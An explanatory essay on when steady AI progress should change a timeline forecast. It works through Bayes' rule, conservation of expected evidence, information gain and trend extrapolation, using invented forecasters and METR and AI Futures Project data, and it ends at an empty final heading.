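# When steady progress should change a forecast: evidence, stability and overconfidence in AI timelines

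## The claim that every better model should shorten a timeline

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability. Forecasters choose different levels, such as taking over all the programming at a leading company or matching the best human experts at almost every mental task. People who work on AI policy and safety plan around these forecasts, because a ten-year project is of little use if the AI it prepares for arrives in three years.

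Developers release better models every few months, and forecasters have to decide whether each release should change their forecasts. In November 2026, many timelines shortened considerably. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, had reported that Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, was improving its models about twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because AI was helping with the work. Mother Jones, in *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), described forecasters who once thought the gravest dangers were perhaps a decade away and now expected them within a few years. It also described critics who found METR's report hard to judge because Anthropic had redacted the most important evidence.

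If AI progress doubled in speed, forecasters would have an obvious reason to reconsider their timelines. It is less clear what they should do when a new model improves on the last one by about as much as everybody expected. Some people think even this should shorten a timeline, and that a forecaster who doesn't update has probably made a mistake. Others reply that forecasters who already accounted for the improvement have no reason to change their forecast.

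### What a forecast contains

A forecaster's full belief is a forecast distribution, which gives a probability for every possible arrival date, and a single year describes it poorly. The invented example below is made at the start of 2027 and has only seven possible years to keep the arithmetic short.

| Arrival year | Probability | Chance of arrival by the end of that year |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% | 10% |
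| 2028 | 25% | 35% |
| 2029 | 20% | 55% |
| 2030 | 15% | 70% |
| 2032 | 10% | 80% |
| 2035 | 10% | 90% |
| 2045 | 10% | 100% |

The mode is the single most likely year, here 2028, although the chance of arrival by the end of that year is only 35%. The median, the date by which the chance reaches 50%, falls in 2029. The mean is the average of the years weighted by their probabilities, here 2031. Late dates can shift the mean a lot. Moving the last 10% of the probability from 2045 to 2095 raises the mean to 2036 but leaves the median unchanged. A forecast that gives any chance to "never" has no finite mean, which is a good reason to quote medians.

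Spread is the width of the distribution. One measure of it is the standard deviation, which describes how far the possible years typically lie from the mean and is about five years in this example. Forecasters more often give the range between two percentiles. The 80% interval runs from the 10th percentile to the 90th, which in this forecast is 2027 to 2035.

Real timelines have the same lopsided shape and are usually wider. *Broad timelines* (2026), by the philosopher Toby Ord, examines the timeline Daniel Kokotajlo published for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Kokotajlo leads the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and is known for expecting AI early. His most likely year was 2028, with a 27% chance of arrival by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% interval ran from 2027 to some year after 2050. Ord objects that most listeners would take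 "four years", the distance to the median, to mean "between three and five years", although Kokotajlo gave a 10% chance to arrival within one year and another 10% to a wait of more than 25.

Confusing summary figures such as the mode and the median can make a forecast seem to have changed when it hasn't, or exaggerate a real change. The AI Futures Project (2026) objected to press coverage that did this in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. *AI 2027*, the scenario the group published in April 2025, followed what was then roughly the most likely course of events. The Washington Post later compared that old mode with Kokotajlo's new median. His median had moved from 2028 to the end of 2030, but counting from 2027 overstates the delay by about a year.

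### How evidence changes the probabilities

The standard account of how a forecast should respond to evidence is Bayes' rule. In words: take the old probability of each arrival date, multiply it by the probability of seeing this evidence if that date is the true one, and rescale the results so that they add up to 100%. In symbols, with T for the arrival year and E for the evidence:

P(T = t | E) = P(E | T = t) × P(T = t) / P(E)

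The vertical bar means "given". P(E | T = t) is the likelihood, the probability of the evidence if arrival comes in year t. P(E) is the overall probability of the evidence, which is each year's likelihood times its old probability, summed over all years.

Suppose a new model passes a demanding test, and the forecaster in the table thinks a pass had a 60% chance if arrival comes by 2029 and a 30% chance if it comes later. The overall probability of a pass was then 0.6 × 0.55 + 0.3 × 0.45, or 46.5%. The pass raises the chance of arrival by 2029 from 55% to 0.33 / 0.465, or 71%. The mean arrival date moves about a year earlier, but the median is still 2029 because the chance of arrival by the end of 2028 has risen only to 45%.

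The probabilities change because 60% and 30% differ. If the pass had been equally likely under every arrival date, the likelihoods would have cancelled and each probability would have stayed the same.

### The coin and the three possibilities

A participant in an online forum on AI argued that if a new model beats its predecessor and your timeline does not shorten, then either your current timeline or your previous one was probably inaccurate.

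The illustration is a biased coin that lands heads 80% of the time. Before any toss, the chance of three heads in a row is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51.2%. After a first head, only two more are needed, so the chance rises to 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%. Each toss stands for a new model, and heads means that the model followed the scaling laws, the regularities that link a model's performance to the computing power and data used in training. The first head was likely, but it still raises the chance of three in a row because the toss could have landed tails.

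The arithmetic is right, and it refutes the lazy defence that an expected result can never change a forecast. But a coin toss has only two possible results, and heads is the better one. The strongest reply was that a new model can turn out worse than expected, better than expected or just as expected, and that the middle result need not move a forecast in either direction. An on-trend model, one that matches the forecaster's central expectation, is better news than a disappointment and worse news than a leap.

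Another critic pointed out that the proponent had switched events. The original claim was about a model that is better than the previous one, while the coin is about a model that keeps up with the scaling laws, and a model can improve on its predecessor yet still fall behind those laws. Naam describes a similar case in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He reads OpenAI's internal data as showing that models completed longer real-world tasks over time, but that growth from June to October was far slower than the *AI 2027* scenario or extrapolations of METR's measurements implied. Someone who had relied on those extrapolations would have grounds to lengthen a timeline even though the models had improved.

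The same critic accepted that a model which follows the scaling laws is some evidence that later ones will too, but questioned how strong that evidence is. The coin's 80% is known in advance, whereas nobody knows the probability that scaling will continue. A real release also has many features that bear on a forecast besides its place on one trend line.

A further objection was that the analogy doesn't define what counts as "heads". Someone might forecast, for example, a 30% chance of some outcome if AI reaches level X. A new model that falls short of level X doesn't directly test that forecast, however much better it is than the last. The critic granted that the example was a little contrived, but it shows that a release can be informative about when AI will reach a level while leaving open what happens afterwards.

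The proponent answered with a more formal version. Treat AI capability as a Markov process, a sequence in which the forecast for the next step depends only on the present value and not on the path that led there. Write x(t) for the capability observed in year t and X(t+1) for the range of possible values a year later, with their probabilities. When the new value comes in and the forecast for 2030, say, looks the same as before, there are three possibilities:

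- **(a) A certain trend.** Each value follows from the last with no randomness, so the new observation teaches the forecaster nothing. The proponent thought this possible but a sign of overconfidence.
- **(b) A lucky draw.** Other values would have changed the forecast, but the value that came up happens to leave it as it was. The proponent thought this would take extraordinary luck, above all if it happened several times.
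- **(c) Real information.** The forecaster learned something and the distribution changed, so a forecast that looks the same is out of date. The proponent thought this the most likely.

Possibility (a) is hard to defend as a description of AI, where even careful forecasters give intervals decades wide. Possibility (c) has good examples. The length of software tasks that AI could complete had grown on or somewhat above trend for a year, and Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) treated this as a reason to expect fairly fast progress for longer. The result was evidence against the rival hypothesis that growth would flatten out soon after GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, so anyone who had taken that hypothesis seriously learned something from the year even though nothing surprising happened.

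The verdict on (b) is the weak point, because the luck required depends on how exactly the forecast has to stay the same. It would be a coincidence if every probability in a distribution stayed exactly the same after a new observation that had any bearing on the date, but it is ordinary for a median rounded to the nearest year to stay the same. In the worked example above, 16 percentage points of probability moved to the years before 2030, and the median stayed at 2029.

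Changing a forecast can attract as much suspicion as keeping it. After the METR report, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that readers making major revisions were probably right to do so, but that needing to make them showed an earlier mistake. The AI companies had been describing the speed-up in public for months, he argued, and Anthropic had put it at 1.5 times or more six weeks before. He may well be right that these readers ignored available information, but a large revision does not always expose an error. Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time* recounts that Kokotajlo had given about a 4% chance to an acceleration like the one that occurred. Events with a 4% chance happen one time in 25. A forecaster who sees one should revise their forecast substantially, but that does not by itself mean the 4% was a mistake.

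### What "unchanged" can mean

Much of the disagreement comes from the word "timeline", which can mean either the expected arrival date or the time remaining until then. A forecaster who predicts 2030 in both January 2025 and January 2026 has kept the same date, but the remaining time has dropped from five years to four. One who answers "five years" on both occasions has kept the same remaining time but moved the date to 2031. Either might say that their timeline has not changed. If "shorten" refers to the remaining time, the first forecaster's timeline would have shortened even if they had ignored every new model.

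By the AI Futures Project's reconstruction, Kokotajlo's median for artificial general intelligence stayed at 2027 from December 2022 to January 2025, although GPT-4 and many other models came out in that time. His expected wait fell from about four and a half years to two and a half because time had passed. On the forecasting site Metaculus, by contrast, the average expected wait for such AI fell from about 50 years to about 5 within five years, according to a graph that Ord reproduces. The passage of time accounts for five years of that 45-year drop, and the other 40 came from forecasters moving the date earlier.

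The other ambiguity is whether "timeline" means the median or the whole distribution. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026) that their timelines had become only slightly shorter, but that better modelling and evidence had made them somewhat more confident. Kokotajlo was more confident partly because three separate methods of estimating when AI would take over coding had given nearly the same answer. Such agreement can narrow a distribution without moving its centre. Halstead thought the group's computer model gave too narrow a distribution and widened it, lowering the chance of arrival by January 2030 from 70% to 60% and by January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%.

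An on-trend release can also narrow a forecast. A forecast of AI capability in 2030 has to allow for five years of uncertain progress if it is made in 2025, but only four if it is made in 2026. If the first year went as expected, the centre of the forecast may be unchanged, but some of the very high and very low levels of capability have become less likely.

A forecaster's views can change even when the distribution stays the same, if the sameness comes from answering a different question. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* also clarified that dates given from then on would assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowdown, for example. A forecaster who had been allowing for a slowdown and repeated the old date under the new assumption would in effect be predicting slower technical progress than before.

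So a reader who meets an unchanged forecast has several things to ask:

- Is it still a forecast of the same milestone, under the same assumptions?
- Has the date stayed the same, or the remaining time?
- Has the whole distribution stayed the same, or only its median, and to the nearest month or the nearest year?
- What did the forecaster expect of the new model before it came out?
- Which results would have moved the forecast, in which direction and how far?
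- If this result was more likely under an early arrival than a late one, what other evidence cancelled it out?

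## Testing whether an observation should move a forecast

Forecasters can work out what a new model would mean for their timelines before anyone releases it, and this is the best time to do it. Once they have seen the result, it is easy to believe that they expected it all along. The calculation has four steps:

1. List the results the release could have, such as "behind the trend", "on trend" and "ahead of the trend", so that exactly one of them must happen.
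2. For each possible arrival date, write down the likelihood of every result. For any one date the likelihoods add up to 100%.
3. Wait for the release and see which result occurred.
4. Apply Bayes' rule: multiply each date's old probability by its likelihood, then divide by the sum of the products.

Estimating the likelihoods in step 2 is the hard part. A forecaster has to imagine a world in which AI arrives in, say, 2029, and estimate how good the models of 2027 would be. The August 2025 post from Redwood Research applies this method to AI that can do all AI research and development without people. Arrival by the start of 2029 would probably require AI to complete month-long tasks with 80% reliability a year earlier. The length of the tasks AI can complete would then have to double every 96 days on average. In 2025 it had doubled about every 135 days, which was too slow for such an early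 arrival. The author cut the chance of arrival by the start of 2029 from about 25% to 15%, even though the 2025 pace was faster than the long-run average of one doubling every 210 days.

One reader asked whether the author was reading too much into GPT-5, the model OpenAI had just released. OpenAI might have wanted a cheap model that matched its competitors while it worked on something better. In that case, a modest GPT-5 would have been nearly as likely whether AI timelines were short or long, and should hardly have moved the forecast. This objection is fair if the update was based on GPT-5 alone, but weaker if it also drew on the rest of the year's progress.

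### The condition for no change

Bayes' rule can be rearranged to show what happens to the probability of a single date:

P(T = t | E) = P(T = t) × [P(E | T = t) / P(E)]

The probability of arrival in year t stays the same only if the fraction in brackets equals 1, meaning the result was exactly as likely under that date as it was overall. The whole distribution stays the same only if this is true of every date the forecaster thinks possible, in which case all the likelihoods equal P(E) and therefore each other. Conversely, if the result is equally likely under every date, P(E) equals that shared likelihood, so every fraction is 1 and the forecast doesn't change.

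A result therefore leaves a forecast unchanged if and only if it was equally likely under every possible arrival date. Even a surprising result changes nothing if it had, say, the same 2% chance under every date.

Suppose a forecaster called Ana thinks AI will arrive in 2029, 2032 or 2038, and gives each year a one-third chance. Her mean date is 2033. Before the next release she writes down these likelihoods:

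| Result | If arrival is in 2029 | If arrival is in 2032 | If arrival is in 2038 | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behind the trend | 5% | 15% | 25% | 15% |
| On trend | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Ahead of the trend | 25% | 15% | 5% | 15% |

If the model is on trend, each product is 0.7 × 1/3, the sum is 0.7, and each year's probability stays at exactly one third. A model ahead of the trend would have raised the chance of 2029 to 56% and moved Ana's mean to 2031. A model behind it would have raised the chance of 2038 to 56% and moved the mean to 2035. Ana took the release seriously, since she would have changed her forecast in either of those cases, but an on-trend model, the most likely result, gave her no reason to.

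The on-trend result was likely, with a 70% chance. If each release has that chance regardless of earlier results, the probability of five on-trend results in a row is 0.7⁵, or about 17%. That run is equally likely whichever arrival date is correct, so it doesn't move her forecast either.

### A median that stays while the distribution changes

Another forecaster, Ben, also starts by giving each of the three dates a one-third chance, but he disagrees with Ana about what on-trend progress would mean. He thinks the models would probably be pulling ahead of the trend by now if AI were arriving in 2029, and would probably be falling behind it if AI were arriving in 2038. He therefore puts the likelihood of on-trend progress at 20% if AI arrives in 2029, 60% if it arrives in 2032 and 20% if it arrives in 2038.

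The products are 0.067, 0.2 and 0.067, which add up to 0.333. Dividing each by that sum gives new probabilities of 20%, 60% and 20%. The table also shows what Ben would have believed after the other two results. The assumed likelihoods under the three dates are 70%, 20% and 10% for being ahead of the trend, and 10%, 20% and 70% for being behind it.

| Ben's forecast | 2029 | 2032 | 2038 | Median | Mean | Standard deviation |
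|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the release | 33% | 33% | 33% | 2032 | 2033.0 | 3.7 years |
| After "behind" | 10% | 20% | 70% | 2038 | 2035.9 | 3.3 years |
| After "on trend" | 20% | 60% | 20% | 2032 | 2032.6 | 2.9 years |
| After "ahead" | 70% | 20% | 10% | 2029 | 2030.5 | 2.8 years |

After an on-trend model, Ben's median is still 2032, but he now gives that year almost twice the probability he did before. His mean moves about five months earlier, because 2029 and 2038 lose the same amount of probability and 2038 is further from 2032. Someone who asked Ben for a single year would still be told 2032, but someone deciding whether to prepare for arrival in 2029 would want to know that its probability had fallen from 33% to 20%.

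Redwood Research's actual revision was less symmetrical than Ben's. It moved ten percentage points out of the period before 2029, with five going to the period between 2029 and 2033 and five to the period after. The chance of full automation by the start of 2033 therefore fell from 50% to 45%. The author saw a reasonable case that steady progress should have made full automation by 2033 more likely, but thought the lack of unusually fast progress outweighed it.

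Host Rob Wiblin reviewed the year's evidence for the 80,000 Hours podcast in July 2026, in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (Wiblin, 2026). He explained that what should move a timeline depends on what the forecaster had predicted. He counted five developments in favour of an earlier date, including useful AI agents arriving about a year sooner than he might have guessed. He did not count the growth in the length of tasks AI could complete, because that length had kept doubling every four months, as he expected. Overall, his timeline shortened by about a year.

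Wiblin was right to leave the doubling out if he thought, as Ana would, that it was equally likely whether AI arrives early or late. If he had thought the growth might stall, the doubling should have made very late dates slightly less likely. Evidence that narrows a forecast from both sides doesn't fit naturally in a list of reasons for "sooner" and reasons for "later".

### Why the expected revision is zero

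Ben doesn't know which of the three results he will see, but he can average the forecasts he would hold after each one. The results are equally likely. His probability for 2029 would be 10%, 20% or 70%, which averages to 33%, his current probability. His mean date would be 2035.9, 2032.6 or 2030.5, which averages to 2033.0, also his current figure.

This is true of every coherent forecast. The probability of a date is the sum of its probabilities in combination with each possible result, which gives:

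P(T = t) = sum over all results e of P(E = e) × P(T = t | E = e)

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and rationality, called this rule conservation of expected evidence. He wrote in *Conservation of Expected Evidence* (2007) that a person can therefore look for evidence to test a theory but not to confirm it. If one result would make early arrival more likely, some other result has to make it less likely. A forecaster breaks the rule if they would shorten a timeline after seeing a strong model, and would also shorten it after seeing a weak one because they assume the company must be hiding something better.

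The rule covers probabilities and means, but not medians. Ben's median is 2032 today and will become 2038, 2032 or 2029, with an average of 2033. He can therefore expect his median to move a year later on average without making a mistake.

Philosophers had discussed a closely related principle, Reflection, since Bas van Fraassen proposed it in 1984. Under Reflection, if you learn only that you will give a claim a probability of 60% tomorrow, you should give it 60% today. If you follow this rule for every probability you might hold tomorrow, today's probability must equal their average, weighted by how likely you think each one is.

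Yudkowsky's rule is a theorem about what a forecaster should believe after each result, whereas the reflection principle is about what a person will actually believe. People can foresee that their judgement will be poor. Critics raised cases such as Ulysses, who knew that the Sirens' song would disorder his mind, and van Fraassen (1995) generalised the principle and answered them. Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, treated the future self as an expert adviser, whose opinion you should adopt after allowing for anything you know now that the adviser will have forgotten. Spohn (2023), in *A Generalization of the Reflection Principle*, said the original version was about learning, or changes of opinion for the better.

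Public mood can pull AI forecasters away from the evidence. Wiblin noted that the mood about AI has swung wildly since 2021, partly for reasons unrelated to the technology, and that the public saw GPT-5 as a flop even though it was right on the existing trend. If a forecaster expects to be gloomy next month because everyone else will be, that is no reason to become gloomy today.

### Small steps one way and a rare large step back

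Conservation of expected evidence allows good news to be more common than bad news, as long as the bad news moves the forecast proportionally more. Suppose a forecaster gives a 40% chance to arrival by 2030 and is 95% sure that the next model will be better than the last. If a better model would raise the forecast to 41%, a model that failed to improve would have to lower it to 21%, because the one-point rise is 19 times as likely as the fall.

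This limits the claim that every better model should shorten a timeline. With a 95% chance of improvement, learning only that the new model is better can't raise the 40% above 0.40 / 0.95, or 42.1%, even if a failure to improve would rule out arrival by 2030. If the forecaster thinks improvement alone justifies a bigger increase, the 40% was too low and should rise before the release. The size or nature of the improvement can still justify a large change.

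The biased coin in the forum argument works the same way. A first tail would have lowered the chance of three heads to zero, which exactly balances the smaller but more likely gain from a head. Most AI releases don't have an alternative outcome that would change the forecast as much as a tail would.

In a remark about AI timelines, Yudkowsky wrote that after learning more about a subject, he had sometimes realised that almost any specific fact would have moved his opinion in the same direction. This appears to conflict with his own rule. *Understanding Eliezer’s “Any Fact Would Move Me in the Same Direction”* (2022) resolves the conflict by pointing out that someone who notices this pattern should change their opinion without waiting for the facts. A commenter on the post added that no change is necessary if the common facts would each move the opinion slightly and the rare exceptions would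 move it much further the other way.

Another commenter gave the example of people planning a project who expect some setback to delay it but still predict a finishing date as if nothing will go wrong. An AI timeline can have the same flaw. If a forecaster is sure that something will delay AI but doesn't know what, the forecast should already include the delay.

### How much an observation is likely to teach

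Ben's forecast became narrower after each of the three possible results. The law of total variance describes what happens to the width of a forecast on average. Variance is the square of the standard deviation, and the law divides it into two parts:

variance now = average variance after the observation + variance of the possible new means

The variance of Ben's forecast is 14.0 before the release and will be 10.9, 8.6 or 7.7 afterwards, an average of 9.1. The average drop of 4.9 equals the variance of his three possible means, 2035.9, 2032.6 and 2030.5. So the further an observation might move the mean, the more it narrows the forecast on average.

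A particular result can still widen a forecast. Someone who gives 90% to 2030 and 10% to 2040 has a standard deviation of three years. If the next models are so disappointing that the forecaster now considers the two years equally likely, the standard deviation rises to five years. The forecaster has learned a great deal but is less certain about the date.

Variance misses some changes, such as probability moving between dates in a way that leaves both the mean and the average width the same. A more complete measure goes back to the statistician Dennis Lindley. Lindley (1956), in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, was interested in experiments whose purpose is to gain knowledge about the world rather than to reach a decision. The measure compares the new probability of each date with the old one:

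information from result e = sum over all dates t of P(T = t | E = e) × log₂[P(T = t | E = e) / P(T = t)]

Information gain is measured in bits, where one bit is the information in one toss of a fair coin. The expected information gain is the average over the possible results, weighted by their probabilities. *Optimal experimental design* (2024) explains that this average is never negative, and that it is zero only if the observation is independent of what the experimenter wants to know. For a timeline, independence means that each possible result has the same probability whatever the arrival date. This is consistent with conservation of expected evidence, under which moves in opposite directions cancel out, because information gain measures the size of a change regardless of its direction.

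Ana gets no information from an on-trend model and 0.23 bits from either of the other results, so her expected gain is 0.07 bits, while Ben's is 0.36 bits. Learning the true arrival year would give either of them 1.58 bits. Banerjee (2025), in *Bayesian Effective Dimension from Information Growth*, stresses that expected information is a property of the whole experiment, not of the beliefs that one result produces. An unchanged forecast after one release therefore doesn't show that the forecaster considered releases uninformative.

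The Forecasting Research Institute has applied a similar idea to AI. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 24 experts and skilled forecasters and wrote 75 questions about events that might change people's views on AI risk. Eight skilled forecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how much it would change their probability that AI causes human extinction by 2100. The researchers scored each question by the expected size of the update, so a dramatic event that almost certainly won't happen scored low.

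Some famous milestones scored very low. A popular question about machines matching human intelligence received 0.14% of the maximum score, compared with 6.34% for one about AI causing large-scale deaths and governments responding badly. McCaslin and colleagues had few forecasters, who made quick judgements about very unlikely events, and studied extinction rather than arrival dates. The exact scores matter less than the method, which can be used for any timeline. Forecasters must say how much they expect to learn from an event before they know whether it will happen.

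### How much luck an unchanged forecast takes

The forum proponent thought that possibility (b), in which a result could have changed the forecast but happened not to, would take extraordinary luck. Ana's case is a counterexample, but it depends on the broad category "on trend", which covers a range of scores. Some of those scores may be more informative about the arrival date than others.

Suppose Ana splits the "on trend" category into scores slightly above and slightly below the trend line. A score slightly above has a likelihood of 45% if the date is 2029, 35% if it is 2032 and 25% if it is 2038. For a score slightly below, the likelihoods are 25%, 35% and 45%. The two still add up to 70% for every date, but a score slightly above the line now moves her mean about ten months earlier, and one slightly below moves it ten months later. Banerjee gives the general rule that summarising data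 more coarsely can lose information but never add any, so Ana is ignoring evidence if she has the exact score and uses only the words "on trend".

If the scale is fine enough, every possible result may change the distribution at least slightly. Suppose models would score about 110 on a test if arrival is in 2029, about 100 if it is in 2032 and about 90 if it is in 2038, with errors that follow the same bell curve in each case. No score is equally far from 110, 100 and 90, so none is equally likely under all three dates. A score of exactly 100 favours 2032 over the other two, much as on-trend progress did for Ben.

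In practice people call a forecast unchanged when its headline date has barely moved, and the chance of that depends on how much each release reveals. Take a third forecaster, Carla, whose distribution is a bell curve around 2033 with a standard deviation of four years. She treats each new model as an independent estimate of the arrival date, with a typical error of eight years. The rule for combining them is:

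1 / new variance = 1 / old variance + 1 / error variance

The new mean is a weighted average of the old mean and the estimate, with the estimate getting a fifth of the weight here. The chance that one release moves Carla's mean by less than six months is about 22%. The chance that five releases in a row each move it by less than that is about 0.3%, so the proponent is right to be suspicious of repeated stability in a forecaster like her.

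If Carla thought each release was a much poorer guide, with a typical error of 30 years, those chances would be about 66% and 14%. Five unchanged answers would then be no more surprising than Ana's five on-trend models. Whether a forecast would stay this stable only by luck depends on how informative the forecaster believes releases are, so it helps to know the likelihoods in advance.

Carla can also check the width of her forecast. In her model, the value of a new estimate affects the updated mean but not the updated spread, which *Optimal experimental design* shows is true of this type of problem in general. With errors of eight years, her standard deviation falls from 4 years to 3.6 after one release and 2.7 after five, even if every estimate is exactly 2033. If she keeps reporting the same median and 80% interval, she isn't using the model she claims to use.

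A long enough run should also make Ana doubt her likelihoods. If each result had a 70% chance of being on trend, the chance of twenty in a row would be less than one in a thousand, so progress is probably steadier than she thought. Even five in a row can matter if she was unsure at the start. If she considered 70% and 90% equally plausible as the chance of an on-trend result, five in a row raise the probability of the 90% figure from 50% to 78%. This needn't change her forecast of the arrival date, but if she thinks steady progress makes 2032 more likely and 2029 and 2038 less likely, she has to shift her forecast toward 2032.

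Ana can defend an unchanged forecast by naming the results that would have changed it and the 30% chance she gave them. A forecaster who can't name any such result is treating new models as unrelated to when AI will arrive. That is hard to believe, because if AI does arrive, it will be through those models.

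## Extrapolating a trend as if it were certain

The first of the forum proponent's three possibilities was a forecast that stays the same because the trend behind it leaves no room for chance. Such a forecast needs only today's level of ability, the speed at which it grows, and the level that counts as arrival. If ability doubles every d months and still has to grow by a factor of F, then:

arrival date = today + d × log₂(F)

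The logarithm is the number of doublings that remain. If ability doubles every six months and has to grow 16-fold, four doublings remain and AI arrives in two years. Six months later, if ability has doubled as expected, three doublings remain and AI arrives in a year and a half, which is the same date as before. The forecast date stays the same as long as new models are on trend.

A forecaster who treats a trend as certain gives one date a 100% chance and every other date 0%. Under Bayes' rule, a date that starts at 0% stays there, so even a model far behind the trend couldn't change the forecast. Few people would ignore such a miss. Suppose a forecaster thinks a miss that bad has a 10% chance of happening, and would give later dates a 50% chance if it did. Conservation of expected evidence then requires them to give later dates at least 0.1 × 0.5, or 5%, today. Giving one date all the probability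 is coherent only if the misses that would change the forecaster's mind have almost no chance of happening.

### Counting doublings to an automated coder

The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* from the AI Futures Project extrapolates a trend to a defined milestone, the Automated Coder, an AI that a leading AI company would rather keep than its human programmers. The trend is growth in coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up the company's programming. An uplift of 1 means that AI is no help, so the group extrapolates uplift minus one.

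Kokotajlo's central estimates were an uplift of 2 in August 2026, an uplift of 20 at the finish and a doubling time of five months. Uplift minus one has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months. The table changes one of these inputs at a time.

| Input | Doublings left | Months | Arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's central estimates | 4.25 | 21 | May 2028 |
| Doubling time of 3.6 months | 4.25 | 15 | November 2027 |
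| Doubling time of 7 months | 4.25 | 30 | February 2029 |
| Uplift of 32 at the finish | 4.95 | 25 | September 2028 |
| Uplift of 4 today | 2.66 | 13 | September 2027 |
| Uplift of 1.04 today | 8.89 | 44 | April 2030 |

These alternatives are plausible. Anthropic's staff put their own uplift at about 4 in an April 2026 survey, and the group's more detailed model has a central estimate of 32 for the finish. Kokotajlo treats 1.04 as roughly the lowest believable value for today. That figure comes from a METR study that found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2. METR thought this range was too low because developers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part.

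The forecast arrival date depends more on the doubling time than on how much growth is required. Each extra month of doubling time delays arrival by more than four months, whereas doubling the required growth from 19-fold to 38-fold adds only one more doubling, or five months. Anthropic's surveys showed uplift rising from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so uplift minus one doubled about every two months. Allowing for a recent model that was ahead of the company's usual trend lengthened the doubling time to about three and a half months. Kokotajlo settled on five months partly out of respect for other researchers who thought growth was slower.

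If Anthropic's staff always exaggerate the gain by the same proportion, their surveys still give the right doubling time but the wrong level for today. The table shows how much that error can matter.

The AI Futures Project published full distributions, so it didn't treat this line as certain, but someone who quotes only "May 2028" does. When a reader asked whether OpenAI's Astra model had influenced the August forecast, the answer was no, because the group already expected increasingly powerful models every few months. That is a sound reason to ignore the news that another model is coming, but not to ignore how good the model turns out to be, which outsiders knew little about at the time.

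### Stretching a scenario to fit the observed pace

Kokotajlo also used a second method, in which the forecaster writes a detailed scenario, waits, and checks whether events are roughly following it. If they are, the forecaster estimates how fast events are moving compared with the scenario and adjusts the remaining dates to match. In August 2026, the group judged that AI was progressing at 70–90% of the pace in *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo took 75% as the central figure, which put the Automated Coder in mid-2027, and noted that 60% would put it in early 2028.

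These dates imply that the scenario allowed about 20 months from its publication in April 2025 to the milestone. At 75% of that pace, reaching the milestone would take 20 / 0.75, or about 27 months. It would take 22 months at 90% and 29 at 70%, so the group's own range runs from February to September 2027.

The pace depends on which predictions the group counts. Its largest error was about how much public attention AI would attract, which has little effect on how fast AI improves. Leaving that prediction out would have raised the pace and moved the date earlier. The pace also looked slower because the group had lowered its estimate of how much AI was helping research at the start of the scenario.

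A bigger weakness is the assumption that the ratio will hold. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that, if the estimates in METR's report on Anthropic were right, AI was already speeding up progress by an amount that *AI 2027* had placed five months later. On this measure, actual progress had gone from behind the scenario to ahead of it in three months. Kokotajlo was sensible to give the stretched scenario only a small role, using it to move the August forecast one month earlier.

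### What became of METR's seven-month trend

METR's time horizons provide a test of extrapolation because many people were extending the trend in early 2025. An AI model's time horizon is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. To estimate it, METR times people on a set of tasks, runs the model on the same tasks, fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the human time, and finds where the curve crosses 50%.

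In March 2025, Ziegler, Barnes, Chan and other METR researchers reported a horizon of about 50 minutes for the best models and a doubling time of about seven months since 2019. Starting from one hour, 20 months of growth at that pace is 2.9 doublings, or a horizon of about 7 hours in November 2026. That month, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported horizons of up to 27 hours and a doubling time of 3.6 months. The earlier trend would have reached 27 hours only around the end of 2027. METR had switched to new and harder tasks, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but the switch would have to account for a nearly fourfold difference for the earlier trend to have held.

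The difference grows as the trend lines are extended further. According to Infobae's *Inteligencia artificial* (2025), METR's 2025 extrapolation put a horizon of 167 hours, about a month of work, between late 2028 and early 2031. Growth from 27 hours at the newer pace would reach 167 hours in the second half of 2027.

Even in 2025 there was no single METR trend to be certain about. Ziegler and colleagues noted that growth might have sped up in 2024, and in a revision by METR (2026) the estimated doubling time depended heavily on the starting year. It was about 196 days for all models since 2019, 131 days for those since 2023 and 89 days for those since 2024. Four doublings would take more than two years at the first rate but less than one year at the last. The estimate also depended on the choice of tasks, since the previous set had given 165 days for the models since 2023.

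Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that progress on several measures of capability sped up around the time developers introduced reasoning models in 2024. These models work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI cautioned that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are hard to check.

People who expected the faster growth to fade haven't done better so far. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, calculated that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. It predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once companies were spending a large share of their computing power on reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. The slowdown had not appeared in METR's November figures, since a doubling time of 3.6 months is still tenfold growth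 a year, but it could still come in 2027.

A forecaster who is sure of the trend can also blame a surprising result on poor measurement, and sometimes this is reasonable. The newsletter Understanding AI pointed out that METR's range for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. At the old pace, progress from the bottom of that range to the top would take more than two years, so this one result could hardly show whether the trend had changed.

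The doubling time of METR's time horizons is better established than any single horizon, but it describes only past progress. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) repeated the analysis while allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, although a consistent error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. The analysis did not test whether METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, which could make the doubling time wrong as well.

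### Whether the line measures the right thing

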